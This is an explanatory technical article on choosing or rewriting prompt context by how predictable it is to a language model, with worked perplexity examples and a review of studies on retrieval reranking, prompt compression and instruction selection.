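# Why selecting context by familiarity to a model can improve benchmark scores while reducing generalisation

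## What it means to choose context by familiarity

A large language model answers a question using what it learned in training and any other text included in the prompt. Often more text is available than the prompt needs, so developers have to choose what to include. One method is to prefer text that the model can easily predict, on the view that a model makes better use of wording that resembles its training data. Any rule that chooses or rewrites text on this principle is a familiarity rule.

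Suppose a company builds a question-answering system around such a rule. For each question, a search program returns ten passages, a second program measures how predictable each one is to the model, and the three most predictable go into the prompt. The system could score well on a question set from 2017 and badly on questions about last month's news. Web pages and encyclopaedias have repeated the answers to the old questions for years, so the model may answer them correctly whatever passages it receives. A passage that answers a question about last month contains names and figures that are new to the model. These make the passage hard to predict, so the rule may discard it.

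*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested seven models without internet access, and the results show a gap between old and new questions. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 72.2% of FreshQA, a fixed set of 600 questions, some of whose answers change over time, but only 21.5% of 200 questions built from the news of November and December 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% and 20.5%. With web search, GPT-5.2's score on the news questions rose to 74.0%. Recency may not explain all of the gap, because the news questions were also designed to be harder and required facts from several articles. The experiment did not test a familiarity rule, but it gives an idea of how much of a fixed question set a model can answer without supporting text, and how much its score depends on that text when the events are recent.

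### The parts of a question-answering system

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the words "so long and thanks for" are followed by "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. To produce text, the system picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. It answers questions in the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next token, and after "Charles", "Darwin" is even more likely.

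Context here means the text given to a model along with the question, such as retrieved passages, a summary of them, worked examples or instructions. Textbooks also use the word more broadly, for everything that precedes the next token. The target model is the model that reads the context and produces the answer, as distinct from the second model that many systems use to prepare the context.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the most common way to supply context automatically. A program called a retriever searches an outside collection, such as Wikipedia or a company's files, and returns the passages that best match the question. Some systems put these passages directly into the prompt, while others have a model summarise them first and give the target model only the summary.

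Parametric knowledge is what the target model can produce from its weights alone, the billions of numbers set by training. *LLMLagBench* (2025) looks for the point in time at which a model's accuracy changes, using 1,713 questions that nobody could have answered before the press reported the events concerned. For medical guidelines, however, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found no sharp drop at the model's training cutoff. Accuracy fell in a roughly straight line as guidelines became more recent. The suggested reason is that older guidelines have had more time to accumulate citations, and so occur more often in training text. A model can therefore have poor knowledge of a fact that predates its cutoff.

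A benchmark is a standard set of questions with agreed answers, which researchers use to compare systems. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. The score is meant to indicate how well a system would answer questions it has not yet been asked. This is called generalisation, meaning performance on material unlike what the model saw in training. Such material can differ from the training data in date, subject, style or other respects, and generalisation can get worse in one of these respects without getting worse in the others.

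### Perplexity, with a worked example

The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(token | preceding tokens) )

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the text. Each token contributes the negative logarithm of its probability, which is small for an expected token and large for an unexpected one. The formula averages these contributions and then undoes the logarithm.

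Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the four tokens of a passage. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. This means the model is roughly as uncertain at each step as if it faced 2.8 equally likely options. If the last token were instead an unfamiliar surname with probability 0.001, its negative logarithm would be 6.91 and the average would rise to 2.42. The perplexity would roughly quadruple to about 11.2, even though the other three tokens would be as predictable as before.

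Tokens in real text can have probabilities far below 0.001. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) reports a scientific abstract in which the token "distort", part of the phrase "distortions-sensitive", had a probability of about two in a million. If the surname had that probability, the perplexity of the four-token passage would be about 53. The word is ordinary but was unexpected at that point in the sentence.

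One new fact can make a short passage look unfamiliar but have little effect on a long one. If the same pattern of probabilities continues for 40 tokens and only one of them is the unknown surname, the perplexity is about 3.2. At 400 tokens it is about 2.9, barely above the value without the surname. For the same reason, a summary that keeps all the new names in a news story but cuts the ordinary prose around them should look less familiar than the story itself.

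Perplexity also depends on the model used to measure it. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) compare three very simple models on the same 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. A model that considers each word in isolation has a perplexity of 962, one that also uses the preceding word has a perplexity of 170, and one that uses the preceding two has a perplexity of 109. Models may also split text into tokens differently, which creates systematic differences in perplexity between them (Taylor and McCoy, *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*). An unknown surname, for instance, usually becomes several short tokens, and the number depends on the model's vocabulary. These differences don't affect a rule that ranks passages with a single target model, but a fixed cutoff, such as "discard anything above 20", will not carry over from one model to the next.

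A word's familiarity to a model also depends on the preceding text. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained a model on news up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. They picked out 287 words that had become much more common since the training period, including "Novichok" and "Ardern". The first time such a word occurred in an article, its perplexity was about 695, against 22 for words in general. The second time, its perplexity was about 76 if the first occurrence was still within the text the model could consult, because the model could copy it, and over 2,700 if it was not.

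A familiarity rule's score for a passage therefore depends on what the program reads first. If it scores the passage on its own, every new name raises the perplexity. If it scores the passage after the question, names that already occur in the question add little, but the answer still counts against the passage because the question does not normally contain it. Two studies that both report "perplexity" can thus measure rather different things. *Familiarity-Aware Evidence Compression for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jung, Liu and colleagues, 2024) computed the perplexity of a summary after the instruction, the worked examples and the question. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) scored the whole prompt, including the task input, and averaged over 1,000 inputs.

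### From low perplexity to familiarity

Familiarity is how predictable a text is to a given model. The word also suggests that the model was trained on the text, which is how the idea started. Gonen and colleagues hypothesised that an instruction works better the more often it, or something close to it, occurs in the training data. They tried to check this directly for one task, sorting news articles by topic, but found only 9 of their 108 instructions word for word in the training data of OPT, one of the models they tested. That was too few to analyse, so they used perplexity as a stand-in.

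Low perplexity is a reasonable stand-in for familiarity, because text that a model has seen many times tends to have it. But new text can also have low perplexity if it is conventional. *Spectrum Projection Score* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) describes perplexity as a measure of how typical a text is, and notes that it is sensitive to style and length. In a summary examined in the paper, the tokens with the highest probability were "the", "of" and the comma. The names "Jeff" and "Emma" and the word "French" stood out only under a different measure, designed to pick up distinctive content. The answer to a factual question is more likely to be a distinctive word such as "Jeff" than a common one such as "the".

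### Choosing, rewriting and picking examples

Developers apply the principle in three ways, and the risk is not the same in each.

The simplest way to choose context by familiarity is to select from existing texts. Gonen and colleagues generated about a hundred paraphrases of the instructions for each task and preferred those with the lowest perplexity. Others rank retrieved passages or candidate summaries. Because this kind of selection doesn't change the wording of the texts, it can do harm only by leaving out one that the target model needed. With instructions, there is little risk of this because the paraphrases all describe the same task.

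Rewriting context goes further than selecting it. Jung and colleagues let the target model influence the wording of a summary as another model writes it, so that the summary is more predictable to the target model. The summary can omit a new fact even when the retriever found the right passage. The target model may also add facts that the passages never contained, and whether that helps depends on whether they are right.

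Worked examples are sample questions with answers, which show the model what kind of reply to give. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers generally choose them from a labelled collection, by hand or with an optimising program, and that their main benefit seems to be conveying the task and the format. Even examples with wrong answers can improve results. If examples help mainly by conveying task and format, preferring predictable examples should harm performance on new material less than preferring predictable evidence, because nobody expects the examples to contain the answer to the new question.

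### The possibility to be examined

Selecting context by familiarity may raise scores on established benchmarks partly because the target model already contains many of the answers. It may also lower accuracy when the answer has to come from the context and consists of tokens the model could not have predicted.

Some evidence suggests that language models do worse on text written after their training data. Lazaridou and colleagues compared two models with the same design and amount of training text, only one of which had seen articles from 2018 and 2019. On a test set from those two years, the model without recent text had a perplexity 6% higher on one news collection and 16% higher on another. The gap widened fastest for proper nouns and numbers, which are the answers to many factual questions. These models were small by later standards, but the problem has persisted. *Asking For An Old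 Friend* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which newer models were more capable overall but often deteriorated faster on material from after their release.

Other results give some reason to doubt the trade-off. Lazaridou and colleagues also ran a reading test on 10,000 questions about news stories from 2009, with the story in the prompt. A model whose training data ended in 2008 and one whose data ran to the end of 2009 both had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 0.47. An out-of-date model can evidently use unfamiliar news when it is in the prompt. If a familiarity rule does harm, it most likely does so earlier, when it selects what the model reads.

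Even for recent events, choosing the most familiar passage does not always do harm. When all ten candidate passages report the same event, they share the same new names, and their differences in perplexity may mostly reflect style and length. The rule would then choose more or less arbitrarily among passages that all contain the answer. The risk is greater when a fluent but outdated page, full of names the model knows, competes with a two-line bulletin that has the current answer.

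## How familiarity differs from relevance, usefulness and surprise

Researchers can use a language model's token probabilities to calculate several scores for the same passage. They use the words "perplexity" and "likelihood" for more than one of these scores, so the scores are easy to confuse. The scores differ in which tokens the model predicts (those of the passage, the question or the answer) and in what it reads beforehand.

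### Four formulas

Familiarity depends on the probability of the passage itself. For a passage of n tokens, it is the average from the perplexity formula, without the minus sign:

familiarity = (1/n) × Σ log P(passage token | preceding passage tokens)

The most familiar passage is therefore the one with the lowest perplexity.

Relevance means that a passage is about the subject of the question. One way to measure it is to have the model read the passage and then calculate how probable the question is. For a question of m tokens,

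relevance = (1/m) × Σ log P(question token | passage, preceding question tokens)

Usefulness is the amount by which a passage raises the probability of the correct answer:

usefulness = log P(answer | question, passage) − log P(answer | question)

A positive value means that the passage helps, and a negative value means that it misleads.

Surprise belongs to a single token:

surprise = −log₂ P(token | preceding tokens)

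Surprise is measured in bits. A token with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. The average surprise of a passage is its familiarity with the sign reversed and the logarithm taken in a different base. Surprise differs from familiarity in how it is used, because some compression programs calculate it for every token to decide which ones to delete.

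### An agency with a new head

Suppose a user asks, "Who is the new head of the Tidal Survey Agency?" The agency is invented, and so are the three passages that a search program returns:

- a stock description: "The Tidal Survey Agency is a government body that measures sea levels. The minister appoints the head of the agency."
- a news bulletin: "Maren Okulis took over at the Tidal Survey Agency on Monday."
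- an irrelevant passage: "Regular exercise is good for people of all ages and can help them sleep better."

The model's training data never mentions Okulis in this role, and without a passage the model gives her name a probability of 0.001. The table shows plausible values for each score.

| Score | Stock description | News bulletin | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the passage alone | 14 | 40 | 8 |
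| Perplexity of the passage after the question | 7 | 22 | 9 |
| Relevance (average log probability of a question token) | −0.9 | −1.3 | −3.1 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.002 | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| Usefulness | 0.7 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Average surprise, in bits | 3.8 | 5.3 | 3.0 |

A familiarity rule that scores each passage on its own would choose the advice about exercise, which consists of common words in a common order. If the rule scores each passage after the question, which already contains the agency's name, it would choose the stock description instead, and the bulletin would rank last in both cases.

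The relevance score also puts the stock description first, though for a different reason. That passage contains both the agency's name and the words "the head of the agency", so the question follows naturally from it. The bulletin uses "took over" instead. This result depends on the wording, since a bulletin that began "The new head of the Tidal Survey Agency is" would probably have come first.

The usefulness score is the only one that favours the bulletin for containing the answer. A rule that chose the passage with the highest average surprise would also choose the bulletin, but it would choose a page of misprints instead if one were available.

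### Question likelihood as a measure of relevance

A reranker reorders the passages a retriever has found. *Improving Passage Retrieval with Zero-Shot Question Generation* (Sachan, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes one built from the relevance formula above. The reranker gave a language model each passage with an instruction to write a question based on it, then calculated how probable the user's actual question was under the model. The model needed no extra training.

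The connection with familiarity comes from Bayes' rule:

log P(passage | question) = log P(question | passage) + log P(passage) − log P(question)

The last term is the same for every passage, so it does not affect the ranking. The middle term is the familiarity of the passage, summed over its tokens instead of averaged. Sachan and colleagues left it out because they assumed, for simplicity, that all passages are equally probable before anyone asks a question.

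This omission matters because passages are much longer than questions. A 130-token passage has a log probability of about −299 if its perplexity is 10 and about −323 if its perplexity is 12, a difference of 24. For a ten-token question, the stock description and the irrelevant passage in the table differ by only 22. If the familiarity term were included, a slightly more predictable passage on the wrong subject could therefore outrank one on the right subject.

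The method worked well without the term. On Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google, keyword search alone placed a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 62.9% of the test questions. Reranking the top 1,000 passages raised this to 78.6%.

Sachan and colleagues also tried the reverse, ranking passages by their average log probability given the question, which applies a familiarity rule to evidence. With both language models they tried, this ranking found fewer answers than the original retrievers did. The experiment shows that a familiarity rule can leave out the evidence even on an established dataset, though it measured only whether the selected passages contained the answer, not whether a model then answered correctly.

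A relevant passage may still be useless. *Less is More for RAG* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard measure of ranking quality with the quality of the final answers. The correlation was generally weak when the model received one passage, and could be negative when it received five. The paper suggests that redundant or mildly conflicting passages make the model less certain of the key tokens. *Rethinking the Reranker* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that retrieving more of the right passages did not guarantee more correct answers.

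### Answer likelihood and REPLUG

A developer can select for usefulness by training the retriever on the target model's own predictions. *REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) did this without changing the language model. It trained the retriever on 800,000 stretches of ordinary text, each 256 tokens long. The first half of each served as the question and the second half as the answer.

For each example, the retriever fetched 20 documents and turned their similarity scores into a probability distribution. The language model calculated the probability of the second half of the text given the first half and each document separately. The program turned these 20 probabilities into a second distribution, which gave more weight to documents that made the second half more likely. It then adjusted the retriever to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between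 the two distributions.

Shi and colleagues describe REPLUG's aim as finding documents that lead to lower perplexity, by which they mean the perplexity of the text to be predicted. A familiarity rule would instead use the perplexity of the document itself. Under REPLUG, a document full of unknown names can score highly if those names also occur in the answer. REPLUG omits the second half of the usefulness formula, the probability of the answer without a document. This doesn't change the ranking, because the omitted term is the same for every document for any one question. It matters only when a system has to decide whether to include a document at all.

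The trained retriever did better than the untrained one, but how much better depended on the task. Across eight models, documents from the untrained retriever improved the prediction of ordinary text by 4.7% on average, and documents from the trained one by 7.7%. On MMLU, the model Codex scored 68.3% without documents, 71.4% with the untrained retriever and 71.8% with the trained one, so nearly all of the gain came without training the retriever. *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (Gong, Sun and Li, 2026) reports a training method that beat REPLUG on two question sets with two small models.

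### Stand-ins for the correct answer

The usefulness formula requires the correct answer, which a system does not have when it is in use. REPLUG therefore uses known text to train the retriever, which afterwards selects documents using only the question.

Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, took a similar approach with a different score. They gave the model all the retrieved passages, removed them one at a time and measured how much worse the answer became. Because this requires the correct answer and a separate run of the model for every passage, they trained a small model to predict the scores. In one example, which resembles the agency case, relevance scores favour passages that mention "Trump" and "vice president", but the useful ones are about Trump's second presidency and his vice president, Vance.

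Removing a passage can give a different measure of its usefulness than adding it. If two bulletins both name Okulis, each is useful on its own, but removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. Deng and colleagues therefore removed passages that duplicated another's meaning before they calculated the scores.

On Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B answered 37.0% of questions correctly with all ten retrieved passages, 42.5% with the passages that the small model selected, and 45.8% when the selection used the true scores. With an older selector, trained on the likelihood of the answer given each passage separately, accuracy was only 29.9%, lower than with no selection. A selector trained on answer likelihood can evidently reduce accuracy if its predictions are poor or if it does not account for how passages work together.

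Song and colleagues measure the target model's uncertainty, which does not require a known answer. The model writes an answer with and without the passage. At each step they calculate how evenly the probability is spread over the leading candidate tokens, then average the result over the answer. The passage's score is how much this average falls when the passage is added. In a typical test with several passages, selecting by this score raised answer quality by 12–20% relative to the original retriever and cut the input by more than three quarters.

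This stand-in can fail because a model can be certain and wrong. An old page naming the previous head of the agency might reduce the model's uncertainty just as much as the bulletin does, and could do so more easily if the name is already somewhat familiar to the model. Although the uncertainty score does not measure familiarity, it could also favour the outdated page in a case like this.

### Questions the model can already answer

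Usefulness also cannot be much above zero when the model is already very likely to give the correct answer. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.95 without a passage, a perfect passage can only raise it to 1, which gives a score of about 0.05. A misleading passage can still have a large negative score.

*InfoGain-RAG* (2025) shows how common low scores are. It subtracted the model's confidence in the correct answer without a document from its confidence with one, using plain probabilities instead of logarithms. For 110,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, about 70,000 cases had a gain above 0.5, 150,000 had a loss of more than 0.2, and 1.2 million had a change of at most 0.05 either way. A score near zero, as in the last group, can mean that the document was worthless or that the model did not need it.

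*LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as useful only if the model answers correctly with it and incorrectly without it. Llama 3.1 8B answered 75.5% of the paper's TriviaQA questions correctly without any passage, so no passage could count as useful for those questions. On two of the paper's three datasets, only about half of the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence were useful to a given model.

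The same study provides some support for familiarity. Among the passages that annotators had marked as evidence, the useful ones had lower perplexity than the rest, most clearly on Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models make better use of text they find easy to process. Differences in format or style might also explain the result. Prior knowledge does not readily explain it, because passages about facts the model already knows should be fairly predictable, yet they would count as not useful. The comparison covers only passages that people had already judged to contain evidence, so it suggests that familiarity may help to choose between two bulletins that both name Okulis, but not between a bulletin and a stock description.

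### Compression by surprise

Prompt compression shortens the text that a target model has to process, often by deleting the tokens that a small language model predicts most easily. Selective Context, introduced in *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2023), calculates the surprise of each token and can add up the values over phrases or sentences to remove whole units instead of scattered words. *Lossless Token Sequence Compression via Meta-Tokens* (2025) describes LLMLingua as dropping every token whose perplexity is below a threshold.

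This is the opposite of a familiarity rule, which keeps predictable text. A system that combined the two would select the most predictable passages and then delete their most predictable parts.

The case for deleting predictable tokens is that a reader can fill them in. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) tests this fairly directly by deleting part of a text and having a language model reconstruct it. Deleting the least surprising tokens first improved the choice of tokens, especially under strong compression. Surprise is therefore a sensible guide for reconstruction, but answering a question is a different task, because some surprising tokens are irrelevant to the answer and some predictable ones are relevant.

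In the bulletin, "Maren Okulis" and "Monday" are both surprising, but only the name answers the question. If a second sentence began "Okulis said", the repeated name would be easy to predict, and deleting it might do no harm. But a compressor that scored both sentences before deleting anything would treat the second name as redundant because of earlier text that it might then delete. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *DAC* that deleting even a tenth of the tokens made many of the remaining ones much more surprising, usually because the token just before them had been deleted.

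### Predictable tokens that matter

*The Perplexity Paradox* (Johnson, 2026) examined whether compression deletes predictable tokens that a task depends on. It proposed that compression keeps programming keywords because they are unusual to a language model, but deletes numbers in maths problems because they are predictable. In "The farmer has 15 apples", a number is predictable after "has", but the problem can't be solved without it.

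Johnson analysed 723 tokens from code and maths prompts. The tokens that the compressor kept had a mean perplexity of 143,768, compared with 2.03 for those it removed. Mean perplexity was 9,195 for numbers, 11,697 for content words such as "farmer", and 928,636 for Python keywords.

The gap between kept and removed tokens is very large, but the evidence about numbers is weak. With only 54 numbers and 105 content words, and standard deviations of about 59,000 and 108,000, a difference of 2,500 between the means could easily be chance. The figures also pool code and maths prompts, although the hypothesis concerns numbers in maths. For the 46 Python keywords, the mean and standard deviation are close to what they would be if one token accounted for nearly the whole total. The farmer example also has a problem, because a model may predict that some number comes next without predicting that it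 is 15.

The programming experiments give clearer evidence that compression loses essential text. In 1,800 trials on short Python problems, models passed 54.7% with the full prompt, 32.3% when the compressor kept 60% of it and 3.7% when it kept 30%. Johnson then ran 488 trials at strong compression, and in half of them he restored the function signature, the line that gives a function's name and inputs. Restoring it raised the pass rate from 5.3% to 39.3% and cut errors caused by an undefined name from 86.1% to 6.1%.

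This shows that a few missing tokens can ruin an otherwise adequate prompt, but not that they were dropped because they were predictable. Signatures contain the keywords that, according to Johnson, compression tends to preserve. The main compressor also seems to have been LLMLingua-2, which selects tokens using a classifier trained on texts that GPT-4 had shortened, rather than ranking them by surprise.

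*Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues, 2025) tested the original LLMLingua, which does use surprise. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, Mistral 7B answered 66.4% correctly with the full text, 30.6% with the compressed text and 27.6% with no text, so compression removed nearly all the benefit of the documents. When given only the relevant paragraphs, the model scored 69.6% with compression and 77.2% without. One likely reason compression did less harm here is that irrelevant paragraphs also contain many surprising names and dates, which take up the limited space. On school maths problems, compressed worked examples were worse than no examples. The model scored 30.5% with compressed examples, 44.0% with none and 47.7% with full ones.

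Zhao and colleagues compared surprise with attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token. Across 200 passages, the correlation between a token's surprise and the total attention it received was only 0.095. Deleting the tokens that received the most attention harmed answers more than deleting random tokens, so a compressor that selects tokens only by surprise can easily discard something the model relies on.

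Testing whether the answer depends on a token is a more direct way to measure its importance. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) does this for the written reasoning that models produce before an answer. On 100 correct solutions to maths problems, keeping the tokens the answer depended on most worked better than keeping tokens chosen at random or by position. This method applies the usefulness score to single tokens, and it can give a high value to a predictable "15" or an unpredictable "Okulis". Neither low nor high surprise measures importance, because surprise depends on how well the model predicted the token, not on whether the answer requires it.

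## Whether predictable prompts and examples work better

The evidence for familiarity is strongest for instructions. Gonen and colleagues used OPT 175B, a model Meta released in 2022, to sort news articles from the AG News dataset into four subjects. The model classified 40.9% of the articles correctly with the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?", although a human reader would give the same answer to both questions.

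### The case for familiar wording

Researchers who favour familiar wording argue that it helps a model recognise the task, because the model has had many chances to learn what kind of text follows such wording. Gonen and colleagues also cite Razeghi and colleagues, who found that models were more accurate on numerical problems whose terms were more common in the training data. On this view, a familiar instruction makes an existing ability easier to use without adding a new ability or hinting at the answer, so it should help on new inputs as much as on old ones.

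Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, describe task recognition as an inference from evidence. The model starts with some probability for each task it learned in training, and each part of the prompt makes some tasks more likely than others:

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(task) × P(instruction | task) × P(question | task) × Π P(example | task)

The product at the end runs over the worked examples. An instruction helps if it is more probable under the intended task than under the alternatives, which will be the case if the instruction and the task often appeared together in training.

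Perplexity reflects how likely an instruction is overall, but recognising the task depends on how likely the instruction is under one task compared with another. In Indian English, for example, "please revert with the numbers" means "please reply with the numbers", but in programming "revert" means to undo a change. The word may be predictable because it is common in the training data, yet still lead the model to the wrong task.

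### Tests with OPT and Bloom

Gonen and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 on three sizes of OPT and on Bloom 176B, a multilingual model. The tasks were translating single words, finding antonyms and seven kinds of text classification. For each task, they wrote a few instructions by hand, then produced more by paraphrasing them with GPT-3 and machine-translating them into other languages and back. The prompts contained no worked examples. Every instruction was paired with the same inputs, so the differences in perplexity between prompts came from the instructions.

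They also turned the idea into a method called SPELL, which selects the candidate prompts with the lowest perplexity. The table below gives the rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy, which is −1 if a more predictable prompt is always more accurate. It also gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the three prompts SPELL chose and the handwritten ones.

| Task | Correlation, OPT 175B | SPELL, OPT 175B | Correlation, Bloom | SPELL, Bloom |
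|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news subjects) | −0.81 | +6.5 | −0.44 | −12.5 |
| Newspop (news subjects) | −0.18 | +10.2 | −0.51 | +10.0 |
| DBpedia (encyclopaedia topics) | −0.42 | −5.7 | −0.21 | +1.0 |
| Emotion (feelings in tweets) | −0.32 | −1.1 | −0.55 | +3.6 |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | −0.02 | +3.1 | −0.26 | +3.6 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | +0.20 | +1.4 | −0.14 | +2.5 |
| Offensive tweets | +0.23 | −2.3 | −0.03 | +7.8 |

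The very strong correlation on AG News with OPT 175B is not typical. On IMDB, OPT 175B showed the reverse correlation, which was clearer (+0.40) when measured with the probability of the correct label instead of accuracy. Bloom showed no significant correlation on IMDB.

Word translation gave the most consistent results. For OPT 175B, the rank correlation was between −0.57 and −0.62 in all nine languages, with success measured here by the probability of the correct word. Part of this correlation came from quotation marks, because prompts that put the words in them were both more predictable and more successful. Among those prompts alone, the correlation was weaker, between −0.28 and −0.38.

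Averaged over the seven classification tasks, SPELL gained 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom. On AG News with Bloom, it lost 12.5 points, although the correlation there was clearly negative. The four handwritten prompts were unusually good, with an average accuracy of 63.5%, compared with 50.3% for all 108 candidates. SPELL's three prompts averaged 51.0%, barely better than choosing candidates at random. Even when there is a moderate correlation across a hundred prompts, the few most predictable ones may not be among the best.

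The prompts SPELL chose also performed more consistently. The accuracy of its three prompts for each task had an average standard deviation of 5.1 points with OPT and 2.6 with Bloom, compared with 6.9 and 7.5 for the handwritten prompts. When the researchers compared equal numbers of prompts, SPELL's standard deviations rose to 6.3 and 3.8, so its advantage with OPT was small.

Another result suggests that familiarity explains only part of the difference in accuracy between prompts. For the classification tasks, OPT 175B and Bloom shared on average 7.1 of their ten most predictable prompts, but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate. If familiarity were the main reason a prompt worked, the most accurate prompts should also have largely overlapped.

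### Rewriting an instruction for the target model

SPELL can only choose from existing candidates. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting*, rewrote the instruction one token at a time. A paraphrasing model keeps the meaning, while the target model pulls the wording towards what it finds predictable. At each step, the program picks the token with the highest value of

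α × log P_target(token | new text so far) + (1 − α) × log P_paraphraser(token | request, original, new text so far)

The weight α was 0.5 in the main tests, and the same model served as paraphraser and target.

Across seven classification datasets, the rewritten instructions raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points with Mistral-7B and 1.9 with Starling-7B. Starling's gain came from CoLA, where accuracy rose by 14.4 points, while accuracy on the other six datasets fell by an average of 0.2 points. Llama 3 8B improved on all four datasets tested, by between 1.7 and 5.1 points. Ordinary paraphrases, written without favouring predictable wording, had higher perplexity than the originals in 13 of 14 cases and usually lowered accuracy.

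Liu and colleagues also ran SPELL on these newer models, partially replicating the 2022 work. With Llama 3 8B, SPELL's prompts had lower perplexity than the original instructions on all four datasets. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points on AG News and 1.5 on offensive tweets, but fell by about 2 on Newspop and 7.9 on CoLA. The original instructions were task descriptions in the style of a different collection, so the two sets of prompts may have differed in more than familiarity.

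For Mistral and Starling, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy on AG News was slightly positive, at 0.19 and 0.16. Each figure appears to be calculated from just five averages, one for each method of producing prompts. The figures are therefore weak evidence of a reversal, but they suggest that the result with OPT 175B may not hold for other models.

The clearest gains came with damaged instructions. The researchers damaged instructions for four language tasks by adding typos, replacing words with near-synonyms, or using awkward English translated from other languages. The target model was Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions.

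| Instruction | Original wording | Ordinary paraphrase | Familiar paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 56.7% | 58.3% | 65.9% |
| Typos | 51.0% | 53.6% | 65.8% |
| Replaced words | 52.4% | 57.4% | 67.2% |
| Awkward translation | 49.4% | 54.2% | 64.4% |

An ordinary paraphrase should also remove most typos, so the additional gain probably comes from the more predictable wording. This is direct evidence that familiarity does not always harm generalisation. The models handled instructions that varied in wording and quality better, which is one way a system needs to generalise. The tests did not measure whether the models could use facts that were new to them.

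### Why rewording an instruction differs from choosing facts

An AG News prompt always includes the article and the four possible labels, so a poorly chosen instruction makes the task less clear but doesn't remove any evidence. Choosing the wrong passage can leave the answer out of the prompt, as happens when the stock description of the Tidal Survey Agency replaces the bulletin.

Paraphrases of an instruction have nearly the same content, so their perplexities differ mainly because of phrasing, whereas the perplexities of passages also depend on the facts they contain. Jung and colleagues' FaviComp method extends the token-by-token approach from instructions to retrieved evidence.

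An instruction can lose its content if the program rewriting it puts too much weight on familiarity. When Liu and colleagues raised that weight, α, to 0.7, the perplexity of Mistral's prompts for DBpedia fell from 8.1 to 2.3, and accuracy fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. Another instruction, to classify the sentiment of a text, ended in some random characters and had a perplexity of 78. With a high weight on the target model, the program turned it into a request for the remainder when 101 is divided by 10, which had a perplexity of 4.5 but described the wrong task.

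### Predicting success across different tasks

A familiarity score that ranks different wordings of one instruction may be a poor guide when the tasks differ. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FAMICOM* with questions from 28 multiple-choice tasks. They gave the model each question with worked examples from other tasks, which produced about 100,000 combinations. They also reduced every question to two options so that the number of options would not affect its apparent difficulty.

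Their measure of familiarity had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the accuracy of Mistral-7B. To calculate it, they took the 20 tokens in each prompt that were hardest for the model to predict and measured how similar these tokens were to one another in the model's internal representation, so a prompt whose rare words belong together counts as familiar. They preferred this measure to perplexity because it correlated better with accuracy in their tests, so the figure for perplexity was presumably lower.

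The researchers then also measured complexity, by showing the model some handwritten examples of problems broken down into steps and asking how many steps the new question would take. Lower complexity had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy, and familiarity divided by complexity had one of 0.85. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues chose the measures and how to combine them after trying alternatives, and validated the result on only one model.

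The improvement makes sense because a familiar question can still be hard. A question about a philosopher's views may require one remembered fact, while a question about which film resembles five others requires several comparisons. But a developer choosing an instruction for a given question cannot make the question easier, so complexity is more useful for predicting where a model will fail than for improving a prompt.

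Li and colleagues used the combined measure to choose instructions for Mistral-7B on five classification datasets. It raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points over the original instructions, compared with 3.3 for SPELL. The SPELL figure depends heavily on the original instructions' accuracy on CoLA, which Li and colleagues report as 39.8% and Liu and colleagues as 61.8%. Both papers give 43.4% for SPELL on CoLA, and they agree on the baselines for the other four datasets. With the higher CoLA baseline, SPELL's average gain would become a loss of about 1.1 points.

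### Predictable and known examples

Low perplexity seems to matter less for the worked examples in a prompt. In *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, Chang and Jia (2022) ran tens of thousands of prompts with examples chosen randomly from 1,000 candidates, and scored each example by the average accuracy of the prompts that contained it. Choosing from the 20 highest-scoring examples raised accuracy by an average of 7.7 points over choosing from all 1,000, across five classification tasks and two models, GPT-J 6B and OPT 13B.

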